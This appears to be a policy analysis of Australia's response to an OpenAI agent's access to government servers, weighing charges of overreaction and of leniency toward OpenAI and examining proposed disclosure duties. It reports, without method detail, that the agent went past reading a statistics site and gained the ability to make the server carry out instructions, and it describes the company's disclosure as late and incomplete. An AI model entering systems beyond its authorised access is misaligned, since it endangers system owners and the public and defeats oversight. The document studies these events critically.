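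The Australian standards would apply to frontier companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). OpenAI has a Sydney office, but the standards might not cover a developer with no Australian business whose agent enters an Australian server from overseas. Albanese seems to have recognised this problem, since he called for global standards in September, as The Queenslander's *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reported.

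The duty is also to notify the federal government, but in the Victorian case the people who needed to cancel the exposed key worked for the state. Unless the law also requires notice to the owner of the affected system, state agencies and private companies will depend on how quickly the federal government passes the notice on. In September, that took days even between federal agencies.

### Too much fuss about a weak website

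Some security specialists thought the government had exaggerated the importance of an agent reading a badly configured statistics site. Ministers' later comments partly supported this view. Albanese called the direct implications "minor". Marles said the data was aggregated and the government had since made it public. He compared the site's protection to a fence and said the most sensitive information was behind a "fortress".

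Spending totals need only light protection, but the agent did more than read them. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. Someone with that kind of control might be able to alter official statistics or use the server to attack its visitors, so the method matters even though the data has little value.

The charge of overreaction also fits the government's words better than its actions. Ministers used dramatic language in September, but the steps they then took were proportionate. They commissioned a review, accepted a set of mostly tentative recommendations and added detail to a law they already intended to pass. A narrower criticism does hold up, which is that the government has been much more open about OpenAI's failures than about its own. It can't credibly blame a foreign company for late and incomplete disclosure while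 withholding its own report.

### Too much interest in investment

Others think the government has been lenient with OpenAI because it wants American AI companies to invest in Australia. The government does want that investment. One of the 18 recommendations is to encourage frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work in the country, which is unusual for a review of a security breach. The government also presents the six duties as a way to attract investment.

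OpenAI has not been penalised. According to Bot Mutiny, The Guardian reported that the company would not face criminal penalties over the Medicare access. Bot Mutiny's summary does not explain who made that decision or why. Toby Walsh, who had called for a prosecution, doubts that fines would be enough because the companies are so rich.

The lack of punishment is weak evidence of favouritism, because prosecutors had a poor case under current law whatever ministers wanted. Wanting investment also does not always make a government lenient. OpenAI's plans for Sydney give Australia leverage it would not have over a company with no interest in the country. The joint committee's proposal would use that leverage by making early access to models a condition of training them in Australia.

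The better evidence of leniency is that the government announced a reporting duty and penalties without setting a deadline for reports or an amount for the penalties, five months after the access and two months after OpenAI's email. Some of this reflects the ordinary pace of legislation, but companies also lobby during consultation. The accusation of leniency will be hard to answer if the bill covers only released models, or only incidents that cause serious harm.
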